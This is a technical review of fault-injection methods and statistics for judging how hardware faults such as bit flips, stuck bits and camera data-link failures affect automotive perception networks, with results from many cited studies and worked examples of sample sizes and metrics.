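Injecting faults into simulated hardware takes a lot of computing time. Tyagi and colleagues injected every possible single-bit flip into one small network layer running on a simulated accelerator, which took 2.6 billion simulations and 216,000 processor hours. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues estimated that injecting about a thousand faults into a simulated GPU would take more than 10,000 days, even with LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

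Engineers can save time by simulating only the part of the chip with the fault. Tonetto and colleagues simulated a grid of 64 multiply-and-add units and ran everything else as ordinary software. One layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, took less than 6 seconds on the simulated grid, compared with 76 minutes on a simulation of the entire chip. On average, their injection campaigns took only 6% longer than changing the network's numbers directly. But the simulation doesn't cover faults in the chip's memory, data transfers or main processor.

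Another option is an emulator, a large machine that engineers configure to behave like the circuit. It runs much faster than a simulator but is expensive.

Both methods need the circuit description, which chipmakers rarely share with carmakers. The description also leaves out the chip's physical layout and supply voltage, so testers have to assume which bits a particle or a voltage dip would disturb together. A beam test doesn't require that assumption, but testers can't aim the beam at a chosen register.

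### Permanent faults in a GPU's registers

Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino compared instruction-level with network-level injection for permanent faults. They ran four image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet, Darknet19 and VGG-16) on a desktop GPU and used a modified version of NVBitFI to hold one register bit at 0 or 1 throughout each run.

Each of a GPU's many processors runs many copies of a program, called threads, in parallel. The team first tested every fault in one thread's registers, between 7,233 and 10,945 faults for each network. They then drew about 16,500 faults at random from the first ten registers of every thread on one processor, because the networks use these registers most. For comparison, they injected between 62,435 and 306,750 faults into each network's weights.

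| Faults injected | Share that crashed the GPU | Share that caused misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| All registers of one thread | 32–45% | Up to 10%, but almost 20% for AlexNet |
| First ten registers of every thread | Up to 60% | More than 20% |
| First ten registers, crashes left out | – | Up to 64% |
| Weights, crashes left out | – | Less than 7% |

The paper concludes from the last two rows that network-level injection is generally optimistic. The direction is convincing, but comparing 64% with 7% exaggerates the gap. The 64% is for AlexNet's ten busiest registers and counts only faults that did not crash the GPU. If 60% of faults cause a crash, 64% of the rest is about 26% of all faults. The ten registers are also unusually sensitive because they often hold thread numbers and memory addresses. Across all the registers of one thread, at most 10% of faults caused misclassification in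 three of the four networks.

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, found a similar gap with partly different networks. Instruction-level faults caused misclassification in up to 31% of trials, compared with no more than 10% for flipped weights. Up to 47.5% of register faults caused a crash, but flipped weights never did.

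The two methods also ranked three software safeguards differently, so a manufacturer that relies on network-level tests could choose the wrong one. The instruction-level tests took 96 hours on a single workstation and the network-level tests took three hours on a six-node computer cluster, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in time.

### Transient faults and crashes

For transient faults, network-level injection can instead overestimate how often faults change the output. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. Changing the network's numbers altered the top answer in 2.98% of trials on average, while flipping bits in the simulated circuit did so in 0.55%. Many flips in the circuit have no effect, for instance because the chip multiplies the corrupted weight by zero.

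The difference between the two studies is plausible. A flipped bit in a register may spoil only a few results before the chip overwrites it, so simulating it by changing a weight for the whole calculation overstates the damage. A stuck bit in the same register corrupts one value after another, so changing a single weight understates the damage.

*Thales* seems to contradict this, since Tyagi and colleagues found network-level injection too optimistic for transient faults as well. For AlexNet, network-level injection gave an accuracy loss of 0.7%, while their own method gave 11.4%. But most of the gap comes from control-circuit faults that crash the accelerator, and they count a crash as zero accuracy. When they left those faults out, network-level injection became slightly pessimistic.

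Tests for a car should count program crashes and silent errors separately, because simple monitoring catches a crash. A method that misses crashes may therefore still estimate silent errors usefully, but an assessor can learn little about either from an average accuracy that combines the two.

No single correction factor converts network-level results into circuit-level ones. In the tests by Tonetto and colleagues, GoogLeNet and ResNet50 both had a critical share of 0.97% at network level, but at circuit level the share was 0.61% for GoogLeNet and 0.34% for ResNet50. For DeiT-T, a newer type of network, the two methods differed by a factor of 11. A manufacturer that wants to use the quicker network-level method would have to check it against a smaller circuit-level campaign on its own chip and network, and probably repeat the check after a major change to either.

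### Emulating Nvidia's deep learning accelerator

The NVDLA study by Nabil and colleagues, presented at the DVCon Europe conference in 2025, shows how an emulator can make such a campaign practical. NVDLA is an accelerator whose circuit description Nvidia has published. The team loaded this description onto an emulator and connected the emulator to an ordinary computer, which imitated the main processor and ran Linux, Nvidia's driver software and an image classifier. They could test the accelerator with its real software before anyone had built the chip.

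This arrangement ran ten times as fast as emulating the whole system and 1,000 times as fast as simulating it. With the additions needed for fault injection, NVDLA used only 0.68% of the emulator's capacity, so the method should also work for much larger chips. All five authors work for Siemens, which makes the emulator, so an independent speed test would be welcome.

The results on faults are harder to use because a safety-analysis tool had selected the signals. The team injected single faults and then groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 at once. The accuracy losses mentioned earlier, about 10% for one fault and 95% for 32, are therefore not estimates for randomly chosen faults.

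The paper also calls the 10% a "detection rate" in one place and an accuracy loss in others. Accuracy loss measures the harm faults cause, whereas a detection rate measures the share of faults a safeguard detects. An assessor would need to know which one the 10% is before using it to calculate diagnostic coverage.

A car is extremely unlikely to have thirty-two independent faults at the same moment. One physical defect, such as a damaged clock line, could disturb many signals at once, but it would affect specific signals in a specific pattern. The 95% is therefore best read as a stress-test result.

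### How many trials for a given margin of error

Engineers can rarely test every possible fault. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tested every possible stuck bit in the weights of two small networks. Testing the roughly 17 million faults in ResNet-20 took 37 days, and testing the 141 million in MobileNetV2 took 54 days. For larger networks, engineers have to test a random sample of faults.

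Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed the usual method for choosing the sample size. Let *N* be the number of possible faults, *e* the margin of error and *p* the expected share of faults with the outcome of interest. The constant *t* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The required number of trials is

*n* = *N* / [1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))].

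The formula starts from the standard error of a share *p* measured over *n* trials, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting *t* standard errors equal to the margin *e* gives *n* = *t*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*². The remaining terms slightly reduce the required sample size when the list of possible faults is short.

Since *p* is unknown before the test, engineers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the result for a very long list is

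1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 trials.

A list of one million faults needs 9,513 trials, and the 17 million faults in ResNet-20 need 9,599. The size of the network therefore hardly matters, but the margin matters a great deal:

| Margin of error | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 385 | 666 |
| 1 percentage point | 9,604 | 16,641 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 960,400 | 1,664,100 |

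A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide for some calculations under ISO 26262. In the earlier example of a perception computer with 1,000 FIT of faults, the engineers classed 55% of the faults as safe and had just under 2 FIT to spare, or 0.2% of the total. If the safeguard caught none of the wrongly classified faults, the engineers would need to know the safe share to within about 0.2 percentage points, which takes about 238,000 trials.

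Rare outcomes are also hard to measure precisely. If one fault in 1,000 is dangerous, 9,604 trials will produce about ten dangerous outcomes. The estimated rate would be roughly 0.1%, give or take 0.06 percentage points, so the margin of error would be more than half the estimate. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of the estimate would take about 384,000 trials.

Chip engineers can apply the same approach to the ISO 26262 metrics. *Whose Fault Is It* describes picking random combinations of a signal and a clock cycle, analysing a fault at each one, and reporting the metrics with an error range. The range matters because an SPFM of 99.2%, plus or minus half a percentage point, does not show that a chip reaches 99%.

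The margin of error covers only the uncertainty from testing a sample instead of the whole list of possible faults. It doesn't measure how closely that list resembles real faults. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, corrupted the weights of a driving network called YOLOP in five patterns, mainly by adding random noise. For each pattern, Munir tested 385 of 204,000 possible configurations, which gives a margin of five percentage points. That margin doesn't account for how often a chip would produce any of those configurations.

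### When no trial ends badly

A manufacturer may run many trials without seeing a single dangerous outcome. This doesn't prove that the probability is zero, but it does set an upper limit. If each fault has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance that *n* independent trials all end safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

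If *p* were higher than that, the campaign would have produced at least one dangerous outcome with a probability of more than 95%. One dangerous outcome raises the limit to about 4.75/*n*. The approximate numbers of trials are:

| Limit to demonstrate at 95% confidence | No dangerous outcome | One dangerous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million |

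A manufacturer must set the number of trials in advance. If it kept adding trials after each dangerous outcome until the figures looked good enough, the stated confidence would be too high.

Some claims need only a few hundred trials. If a computer has a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT and less than 1% of those faults are dangerous, its dangerous fault rate is below 10 FIT, the ASIL D limit. In principle, 300 trials without a dangerous failure could show that the share is below 1%. But the trials would have to run with the safeguards switched on and in representative traffic, and they would have to sample every kind of fault in proportion to its real rate, which is much harder than injecting the faults.

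A limit of one in a million matters when raw faults are very common. Suppose bits in a memory flip at a rate of 10 million FIT, and error correction repairs nearly all of them. The rate of dangerous faults stays below 10 FIT only if fewer than one flip in a million has a dangerous effect. Testing that limit with three million trials would take one GPU about 214 days at the speed of the LeNet tests in Turin. A large perception network would probably take longer, although many GPUs could share the work.

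The 3/*n* rule also requires independent trials. If engineers inject 1,000 faults and run 1,000 video frames with each, they obtain a million results. But a fault that does no harm in one frame will probably do none in the next, so the results contain much less information than a million separate trials. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

*F* × *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*],

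where *F* is the number of faults, *m* the number of frames per fault and *r* the correlation between results for the same fault. If *r* is 0.1, the million results are worth about 9,900 independent trials. The upper limit is then roughly 0.03%, not 0.0003%.

The same problem arises when many faults share a few images. *ENFOR-SA* injected 42 million faults but used only 640 images, so its results are precise for those images but less certain for other scenes. For a car, an assessor should ask how many different faults and traffic scenes were tested, as well as the total number of runs.

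### Testing some faults more often than others

A random sample of faults from an entire network can give a good estimate of the overall share that cause failures but a poor one for individual layers. At 99% confidence, Ruospo and colleagues needed 16,625 faults for ResNet-20, but only 27 of them fell in the first layer. For that layer, the margin of error could be as large as 19 percentage points even at 95% confidence. A manufacturer that wants to know which layer to protect needs a large enough sample from each layer.

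**Stratified sampling** provides this. Engineers divide the possible faults into groups, called strata, and take a separate random sample from each. They then weight each group's result by its real share of faults:

overall share = *W*₁ × *p*₁ + *W*₂ × *p*₂ + …,

where *W* is the group's share of all faults and *p* is the dangerous share measured within it.

Suppose a network has 32-bit weights and every bit is equally likely to flip. The engineers know that the highest exponent bit is the most dangerous, so they give it 1,000 of their 2,000 trials and spread the rest over the other 31 bits. If 500 trials on the highest bit have dangerous results and none of the others do, a quarter of all trials are dangerous. But the highest bit accounts for only one flip in 32, so the correct estimate of the dangerous share of flips is 1/32 × 50%, or about 1.6%. Even with no dangerous results in 1,000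 trials on the other bits, up to 0.3% of flips in those bits could still be dangerous.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by grouping values for which a given bit flip causes a similar numerical change. It assigns more trials to groups that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. For activation faults in ResNet8, a small network, it needed 34,934 trials and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 trials and more than seven hours for an earlier method. Testing all 9.4 million possible faults showed that its estimates stayed within the intended margin of one percentage point.

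The reduction in trials was smaller for faults in weights, a factor of 6 to 18, because weights vary less than activations. Bires and colleagues tested only single-bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the reduction for the 8-bit integers that many car chips use is still unknown. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, had already applied stratified sampling to estimates of how many faults a safeguard catches.

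**Importance sampling** also favours the more informative faults, but without fixed groups. Engineers choose the probability *q* of drawing each fault, then multiply its result by *w* = (real probability)/*q* to correct for that choice. *ISimDL* (2023) compares this to measuring the area under a curve by taking more measurements where the curve is high.

For example, suppose one kind of fault makes up one in 10,000 real faults, but engineers inject it in half of their 2,000 trials. Each dangerous outcome from these trials then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 400 of the 1,000 trials have dangerous outcomes, they add 400 × 0.0002/2,000, or 0.004%, to the overall dangerous share. Ordinary random sampling would draw this kind of fault, on average, only once in 10,000 trials.

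Tyagi and colleagues used importance sampling because MobileNet has, by their count, about 3.5 billion possible fault locations, and testing each for one second would take 111 years. They more often tested values that stay longer in the hardware and bits whose flips tend to do more damage. Their estimates had settled after several thousand trials. Estimates from locations drawn with equal probability had not settled by then, and some implied an accuracy above 100%, because a few results with very large weights dominated the average.

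Poorly chosen selection probabilities can also make importance sampling worse than ordinary sampling. If engineers make a dangerous kind of fault very unlikely to be selected, they will probably miss it and report an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. If they exclude it, no weighting can correct for the omission. A safety case should therefore state the selection probabilities and explain where the real fault rates came from.

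### Random sampling and targeted search

Some methods search for the most damaging faults instead of estimating a rate, so Bires and colleagues keep them separate from their own. For example, some rank weights by how strongly the output depends on them, and others repeatedly halve the range in which a critical bit must lie.

A search can find rare dangerous faults in far fewer trials than random sampling. If ten in a million possible faults are dangerous, 9,604 random trials have a 91% chance of missing all of them, while a good search might find several within a few hundred trials. But a search selects faults that are likely to do harm, so if 80 of the 100 faults it selects make the network miss a pedestrian, regulators can't conclude that 80% of all hardware faults would.

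A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have looked in the wrong places. The 3/*n* rule does not apply to such a search, however many faults it tries.

| Claim in a safety case | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of these faults are dangerous | A random sample, or a weighted one with known probabilities |
| This layer is the most vulnerable | A stratified sample with enough trials in every layer |
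| A single bit flip can hide a pedestrian | One reproducible case, however the engineers found it |
| No single bit flip in the weights can hide a pedestrian in these test scenes | A test of every bit in every scene, or a mathematical proof |

A manufacturer may claim that a network tolerates any single fault. Random samples cannot support that claim, but a search can refute it by finding one counterexample. An assessor who doubts the claim should therefore ask for a search before asking for a larger random sample.

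A manufacturer can also combine the two methods. Suppose a network has one million 32-bit weights, or 32 million bits that are equally likely to flip. If a search finds 3,200 dangerous bits, at least 0.01% of flips are dangerous. The engineers can then test 30,000 of the remaining bits, chosen at random. If none of these is dangerous, the remaining bits add at most another 0.01% at 95% confidence, so the total is between 0.01% and 0.02%. These figures apply only to the scenes used in the test.

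## What faults do to a perception network's output

Most random bit flips leave a perception network's output unchanged. When researchers flip bits in the numbers inside a network, typically between one flip in 1,000 and one in 25 changes the result. But those few flips can make a detector miss a third of the objects in a picture, or cover most of the picture with objects that don't exist. Average accuracy can hide such failures, so an approval authority should ask how many images a fault corrupts, and for how many frames in a row.

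### How an error grows or dies

Many camera networks consist mainly of convolution layers. A convolution computes each output value as a weighted sum of a small patch of its input, often three values wide and three high. At that size, one corrupted value reaches nine positions in the next layer, 25 in the layer after that, and 121 after five layers. An error in a weight spreads faster because the layer applies that weight at every position in the image.

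An error can spread widely and still do no harm, because its size matters more than how far it spreads. One slightly wrong product barely changes a sum of several hundred products, but a flipped exponent bit can produce a value large enough to dominate the sum.

ReLU and max pooling, two operations used between convolutions, remove many small or negative errors but let large positive ones through. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. If a fault turns 0.4 into −10^30, ReLU outputs zero and the network loses one value among thousands, but if the fault turns it into +10^30, ReLU passes it on. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. In a block containing 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, a fault that lowers the 0.3 has no effect, but one that raises it to 10^30 makes 10^30 the output instead of 0.5.

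Normalisation layers rescale values according to the size of the values around them. This can shrink a very large error before it reaches later layers.

### Number formats, layers and local memories

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) measured how hardware faults affect the output of four image classifiers. They simulated particle strikes on an accelerator by flipping one bit per run, and mainly counted how often the network's top answer changed.

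In AlexNet, one of the four networks, ReLU or pooling removed about 84% of the faults before they reached the last layer. About 5.5% of the faults that reached it changed the top answer. Of the corrupted values that led to a wrong answer, 80% lay outside their layer's normal range, compared with fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. Range checks use this difference to detect harmful faults.

The number format changed how often faults altered a network's output by a factor of up to 240. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, one with 21 bits for the whole-number part and the other with five. Flipping the highest of these bits changes a value by about a million in the wide format but by only 16 in the narrow one. Faults changed AlexNet's top answer 7.19% of the time with the wide format, about 0.03% with the narrow one, and 0.38% with ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers.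 A designer can therefore make a network much less vulnerable by choosing a format with no more range than the network needs.

A fault's effect depended on the layers that followed it. In AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet, a normalisation layer follows each of the first two convolutions, and faults in those convolutions rarely changed the answer. Faults in the last layers, where every output depends on every input, changed it more often. A third network, NiN, has neither kind of layer, and its convolutions were about equally vulnerable throughout. An engineer would therefore need to measure a new detector before concluding that its last layers need the most protection.

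Memory inside the accelerator was a bigger problem than the arithmetic circuits, which contributed at most 2.5 FIT (failures per billion hours) in any combination of network and format. Local memories hold far more bits, and a weight stored in one may be used in many calculations before the chip replaces it. Li and colleagues modelled an enlarged version of Eyeriss, a research accelerator, with 1,344 processing units that each had 3.52 kilobytes of memory for weights. At their estimated rate of 20.5 FIT per megabit, these memories alone would have about 760 FIT of raw bit flips. They would stay below the 10 FIT limit only if no more than 1.3% of those flips changed the network's answer. Li and colleagues conclude that an unprotected Eyeriss could exceed the limit by orders of magnitude, although they treat every wrong top answer as dangerous.

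In a retrospective eight years later, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, compiled results from several studies of transient faults:

| Network | Task | Number format | Faults that corrupt the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | Classifying pictures | 32-bit floating point | 1.62% |
| NiN | Classifying pictures | 16-bit floating point | 0.28% |
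| VGG16 | Classifying pictures | 32-bit fixed point | 1.04% |
| ResNet50 | Classifying pictures | 8-bit integer | 0.25% |
| DAVE | Driving | 32-bit fixed point | 0.12% |
| A comma.ai network | Driving | 32-bit fixed point | 0.09% |

The driving networks look safest, but the comparison is weak, partly because the studies injected faults in different ways. Also, a network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, has no top answer that can change, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Tolerating larger errors gives a lower failure percentage.

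### From wrong labels to wrong boxes

An object detector gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, whereas a classifier gives one answer per picture. A fault can make the detector miss an object, report a phantom object or put a box in the wrong place. The car may then fail to brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, or brake on a clear road because it reported a phantom one.

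A misplaced box is harder to judge. Testers usually count an object as found if the detector's box overlaps the correct one enough. They measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5. If a fault cuts the bottom 30% off a pedestrian's box, the overlap is 0.7 and the pedestrian still counts as found. But a car that estimates distance from the box's height would place a pedestrian who is 20 metres away at almost 29 metres.

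Some perception networks label every pixel, for example as road, pavement or car, instead of drawing boxes around objects. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that a transient fault can catastrophically corrupt such a network's output. Because this output has no boxes to count, testers need to measure how much of the road the network has mislabelled.

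### Why average precision can mislead

The usual score for detectors is average precision. For each class of object, testers rank the detections from all images by confidence. They then go down the list and track precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

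Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with five pedestrians each, and a healthy detector finds all 5,000 without a single phantom. Its average precision is 100%. Three different faults could then have these effects:

| Effect of the fault | Images affected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 phantoms in one image, with higher confidence than any real detection | 0.1% | 83% |
| 1,000 phantoms in one image, with lower confidence than any real detection | 0.1% | 100% |
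| One missed pedestrian in each of 50 images | 5% | 99% |

The last fault affects 50 times as many images as either of the others, but it lowers the score by only one point.

Qutub and colleagues found both kinds of distortion in real detectors. Single bit flips in the weights of YOLOv3, a fast detector, lowered its average precision on KITTI, a set of road scenes, from 89.4% to as little as 34.4%. In one example with YOLOv3 and KITTI, the faults corrupted only 3.2% of the images. For Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then examines each one, average precision changed by no more than about 0.8%, but in the images where a fault changed the result, the detector lost between 10% and 33% of its correct detections on average.

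### Counting corrupted images

Qutub and colleagues therefore proposed a metric that works image by image. An image counts as silently corrupted if a fault changes the number of missed objects or the number of phantom objects without producing an infinity or invalid number that software could detect. The metric is the share of test runs that end this way. It ignores confidence scores because a phantom object can make a car brake even if the detector is only moderately sure of it.

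The tests covered three detectors, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, all using 32-bit floating-point numbers. The images came from KITTI, from road scenes recorded by Lyft, and from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each combination of detector and dataset used 1,000 images and 50,000 random single-bit flips.

Flips in activations (intermediate results) silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights 1.5% to 4.2%. The damage in a corrupted image depended heavily on the detector:

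| Detector and images | Extra phantoms, activation faults | Extra phantoms, weight faults | Correct detections lost, activation faults | Correct detections lost, weight faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 | 198 | 42% | 23% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 59 | 41% | 22% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 145 | 47% | 21% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 | 7 | 16% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
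| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 | 0 | 33% | 30% |

On KITTI, weight faults made YOLOv3's phantom detections cover 81% of the picture on average, and the mean confidence of all detections rose from 0.52 to 1.00. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore not remove the phantoms. However, obstacles that suddenly cover four-fifths of the picture are easy to recognise as wrong.

Faster R-CNN produced almost no phantoms but missed real objects, which is probably more dangerous because an omission is harder to notice. The choice of detector therefore affects which safety goals are at risk. Faults in YOLOv3 can make a car fail to brake for people or brake without reason, while faults in Faster R-CNN mainly create the first risk.

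The metric can still miss dangerous changes. The pedestrian whose box shrank by 30% would not count, since the numbers of missed and phantom objects stay the same. An image in which a fault hides one pedestrian but reveals another that the fault-free network had missed would not count either. A fault that only corrects a mistake does count. An authority should therefore also ask for position and distance errors.

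### When the same fault affects every frame

A corruption rate of 3% could mean that a flipped weight corrupts three frames in every hundred, which a tracker would easily tolerate, or that 3% of flipped weights corrupt nearly every frame and the rest have no effect.

The evidence favours the second reading. Qutub and colleagues found that almost all the damage from weight faults came from the highest exponent bit, which is one bit in 32, or 3.1%, close to the measured rates. They also tested stuck bits in YOLOv3 on a 126-frame Lyft video, using 1,000 faults in weights and 1,000 in activations. They counted a phantom as persistent if it covered the same area, allowing for some movement, in at least 10 of 15 frames, or about a third of a second out of half a second.

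They estimated that 3% of stuck bits in weights and 1.8% of those in activations cause persistent phantoms. These estimates account for the harmless bits, which they had left out to save time. When the stuck bit was the highest exponent bit of a weight, the probability of persistent phantoms was 96%, and the phantoms covered more than 81% of the picture on average. This bit is one of 32 in each weight, and 96% of 1/32 is 3%, so it accounts for almost all of the estimate for weights.

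Persistent missed objects were much rarer, but this may not apply to other detectors. The test covered only about four seconds of driving and one detector, YOLOv3, which tends to produce phantom objects. Faster R-CNN would be more informative to test this way. For a safety case, the manufacturer should separately report the share of faults that have any effect and the share of frames that each of those faults corrupts.

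### Hardware faults and the network's ordinary mistakes

Perception networks make many mistakes even on healthy hardware, but mistakes caused by hardware faults such as bit flips may be more dangerous. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake in 25 image classifiers. They reported that a misclassification caused by a hardware fault could be up to four times as likely to have a significant effect on safety as one made on healthy hardware.

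The researchers first sorted the network's possible answers by how a car would respond to them. Mistaking a bus for a taxi is not critical, since the car would brake for either, but mistaking a bus for an albatross or a boy for a car is. They did not count mistaking a flower for a boy as critical, because it would only make the car overcautious. That choice is reasonable at walking pace but less so on a motorway, where sudden braking can cause a collision.

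The networks classified pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. In each run with a fault, the researchers flipped one bit in one layer's output.

| Measurement | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified without a fault | 20–35% | 20–30% |
| Critical share of these ordinary mistakes | about 16% | about 6% |
| Injected faults that change the answer | 1–2% | 1–4% |
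| Critical share of these changed answers | 37% | 26% |
| Ratio of the two critical shares | 2.3 | 4.1 |

The explanation is plausible. A fault-free network tends to confuse things that look alike, such as an apple and a pear, but a flipped bit can change a value so much that the network's output has little to do with the picture.

If a network misclassifies 25% of ImageNet images and 6% of those mistakes are critical, it makes a critical mistake on about 1.5% of all images without any fault. If the computer also suffered a new fault during every image, with 2% of faults changing the answer and 26% of those changes critical, faults would add critical mistakes on about 0.5% of images. Even at that fault rate, ordinary critical mistakes would be about three times as common as those caused by faults.

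Real faults are far rarer. A computer with 1,000 FIT of faults, each lasting an hour, would spend about one hour in a million with a fault. On the same assumptions, faults would cause about five critical mistakes in a billion images, compared with about 15 million ordinary ones.

This calculation doesn't show that hardware faults are negligible, because counting single pictures is a poor way to measure danger on the road. An ordinary mistake often disappears as the car gets closer and sees the object from another angle, but a corrupted weight may spoil every view of it. Manufacturers can also find ordinary mistakes in test drives and retrain the network, whereas random faults will keep occurring. The experiment by Laskar and colleagues did not cover corrupted weights or video, so it can't show how much these differences matter. It supports the claim that misclassifications caused by faults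 are more often serious than ordinary ones, but not the claim that hardware faults cause more accidents.

### Faults in the camera and its data link

A fault can also damage the picture before the network receives it. In their November 2026 taxonomy, Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause and provide software that simulates them, including 41 routines for cameras. They class dead pixels, lines across the picture, and pixels burned out by a lidar's laser as hardware faults.

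A single dead pixel should do much less harm than a bad bit flip in a weight. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so the defect can't introduce an enormous value into the calculation, and a 5-megapixel image has millions of other pixels. A dead line of pixels or a large damaged area is more serious, especially because it hides the same part of the view in every frame.

Problems in the data link can have several effects:

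- The lower half of a frame may not arrive. Close to the car, that half usually contains the road surface and the feet of pedestrians.
- The camera's software may crash and leave the last good frame in place.
- Frames may arrive late. The routines delay them by one to eight frames, or up to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

Any test that checks frames one at a time can miss a frozen or late frame. The network may correctly detect every object in the frame, but the objects are no longer where the frame shows them. In their tests, Yuan and Kurdahi count a frame as lost if it arrives later than the perception network can tolerate.

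Possenti and colleagues class lost, frozen and late frames as software faults, but a loose camera connector could also interrupt the data, and their taxonomy lists loosened connectors as a hardware fault for lidar. A manufacturer that copied the "software" label into its ISO 26262 analysis could leave loose camera connectors out of the hardware failure rate. The taxonomy gives no failure rates. Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate the severity levels against damaged sensors or measure the faults' effect on a perception network, so their routines are useful as test inputs but not as evidence of safety.

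*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) measured how missing images affect bird's-eye-view networks, which combine the pictures from several cameras into one map of the surroundings seen from above. The test cars had six cameras. In one test, the researchers removed two, four or five of them, and in another they dropped frames at random with a probability of one-third, two-thirds or five-sixths.

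Averaged over the three levels, 22 detectors kept between 53% and 71% of their normal score when cameras failed, and between 48% and 65% when frames were missing. BEVFormer, a widely used detector, kept 61% and 58%. But this score also depends on how accurately a network locates and measures the objects it does find. An earlier version of the benchmark, *RoboBEV* (2023), lists average precision separately. BEVFormer's average precision fell from 0.416 to 0.155 with missing cameras (37% of normal) and to 0.131 with missing frames (31%).

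Earlier frames helped BEVFormer somewhat when cameras were missing. The full version scored 0.315, compared with 0.288 for a version without memory of earlier frames. Lidar helped much more. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored 0.714 with both and still scored 0.680 when every camera pixel was black.

These tests are harsher than most random hardware faults, since even the mildest removes two cameras at once. They may still understate the danger of losing one particular camera. If the forward camera fails on a motorway, good detection to the sides and rear does little to make up for the lost view ahead.

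### Transformers and vision-language models

Many newer perception networks, including BEVFormer, use transformers. A transformer divides the picture into patches and, in each attention layer, updates every patch using information from the others. An error can therefore cross the picture in one layer, whereas it needs many layers to do so in a plain convolutional network.

Normalisation also works differently in a transformer, which typically takes a list of values, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a list has 1,000 values, half of them 1 and half −1, and a fault changes one to 1,000,000. The mean becomes about 1,000 and the standard deviation about 31,600. Normalisation reduces the faulty value to about 32, but it also shrinks the difference between the healthy 1s and −1s from 2 to about 0.00006, so the information they carried is almost lost.

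*CREATE* (2026) reports this kind of distortion in an AI system for robots. The researchers injected bit flips into the results of its matrix multiplications and convolutions. Normalisation strongly skewed the values in the planner, which decides what to do next, but had much less effect on those in the controller, which carries out the movements. The 2017 finding that normalisation makes a network more resilient therefore does not hold reliably, even across two parts of the same system.

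The finding that low-order bits hardly matter seems to hold better. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) describes a safeguard that overwrites the lowest bit of every weight with a check bit, which makes sense only if the network doesn't need that bit. The paper leaves transformers with more compact number formats to future work, and flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit integer changes a weight far more than flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit floating-point number.

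Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies them in robots, not cars. Models with 8-bit weights tolerated random faults but failed completely after a small number of well-chosen bit flips. One to five flips were enough for models that compute the movement directly, while models that build it up through a process called flow matching needed about 100 to 300. The part that produces the output can therefore greatly affect how many such flips a model withstands, so a manufacturer that replaces it should repeat its fault tests.

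These were attacks, so they don't show how often random faults would cause such a failure. Suppose a model has seven billion 8-bit weights, and flipping any one of 1,000 particular bits would be dangerous. A random flip would have about a one in 56 million chance of hitting one of those bits. But a larger model occupies more memory, so more flips occur in it, and the share of flips that are dangerous can fall without making the car any safer. A more useful figure is the rate of dangerous flips, which is the number of dangerous bits multiplied by the rate at which each one flips.

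Results from convolutional networks are therefore a reasonable guide to which bits to test in newer networks, but not to failure rates or to which layers need protection. The benchmark by Xie and colleagues for bird's-eye-view networks covers damaged and missing images but not flipped bits, so a manufacturer that uses one of these networks would have to inject faults into its own network.

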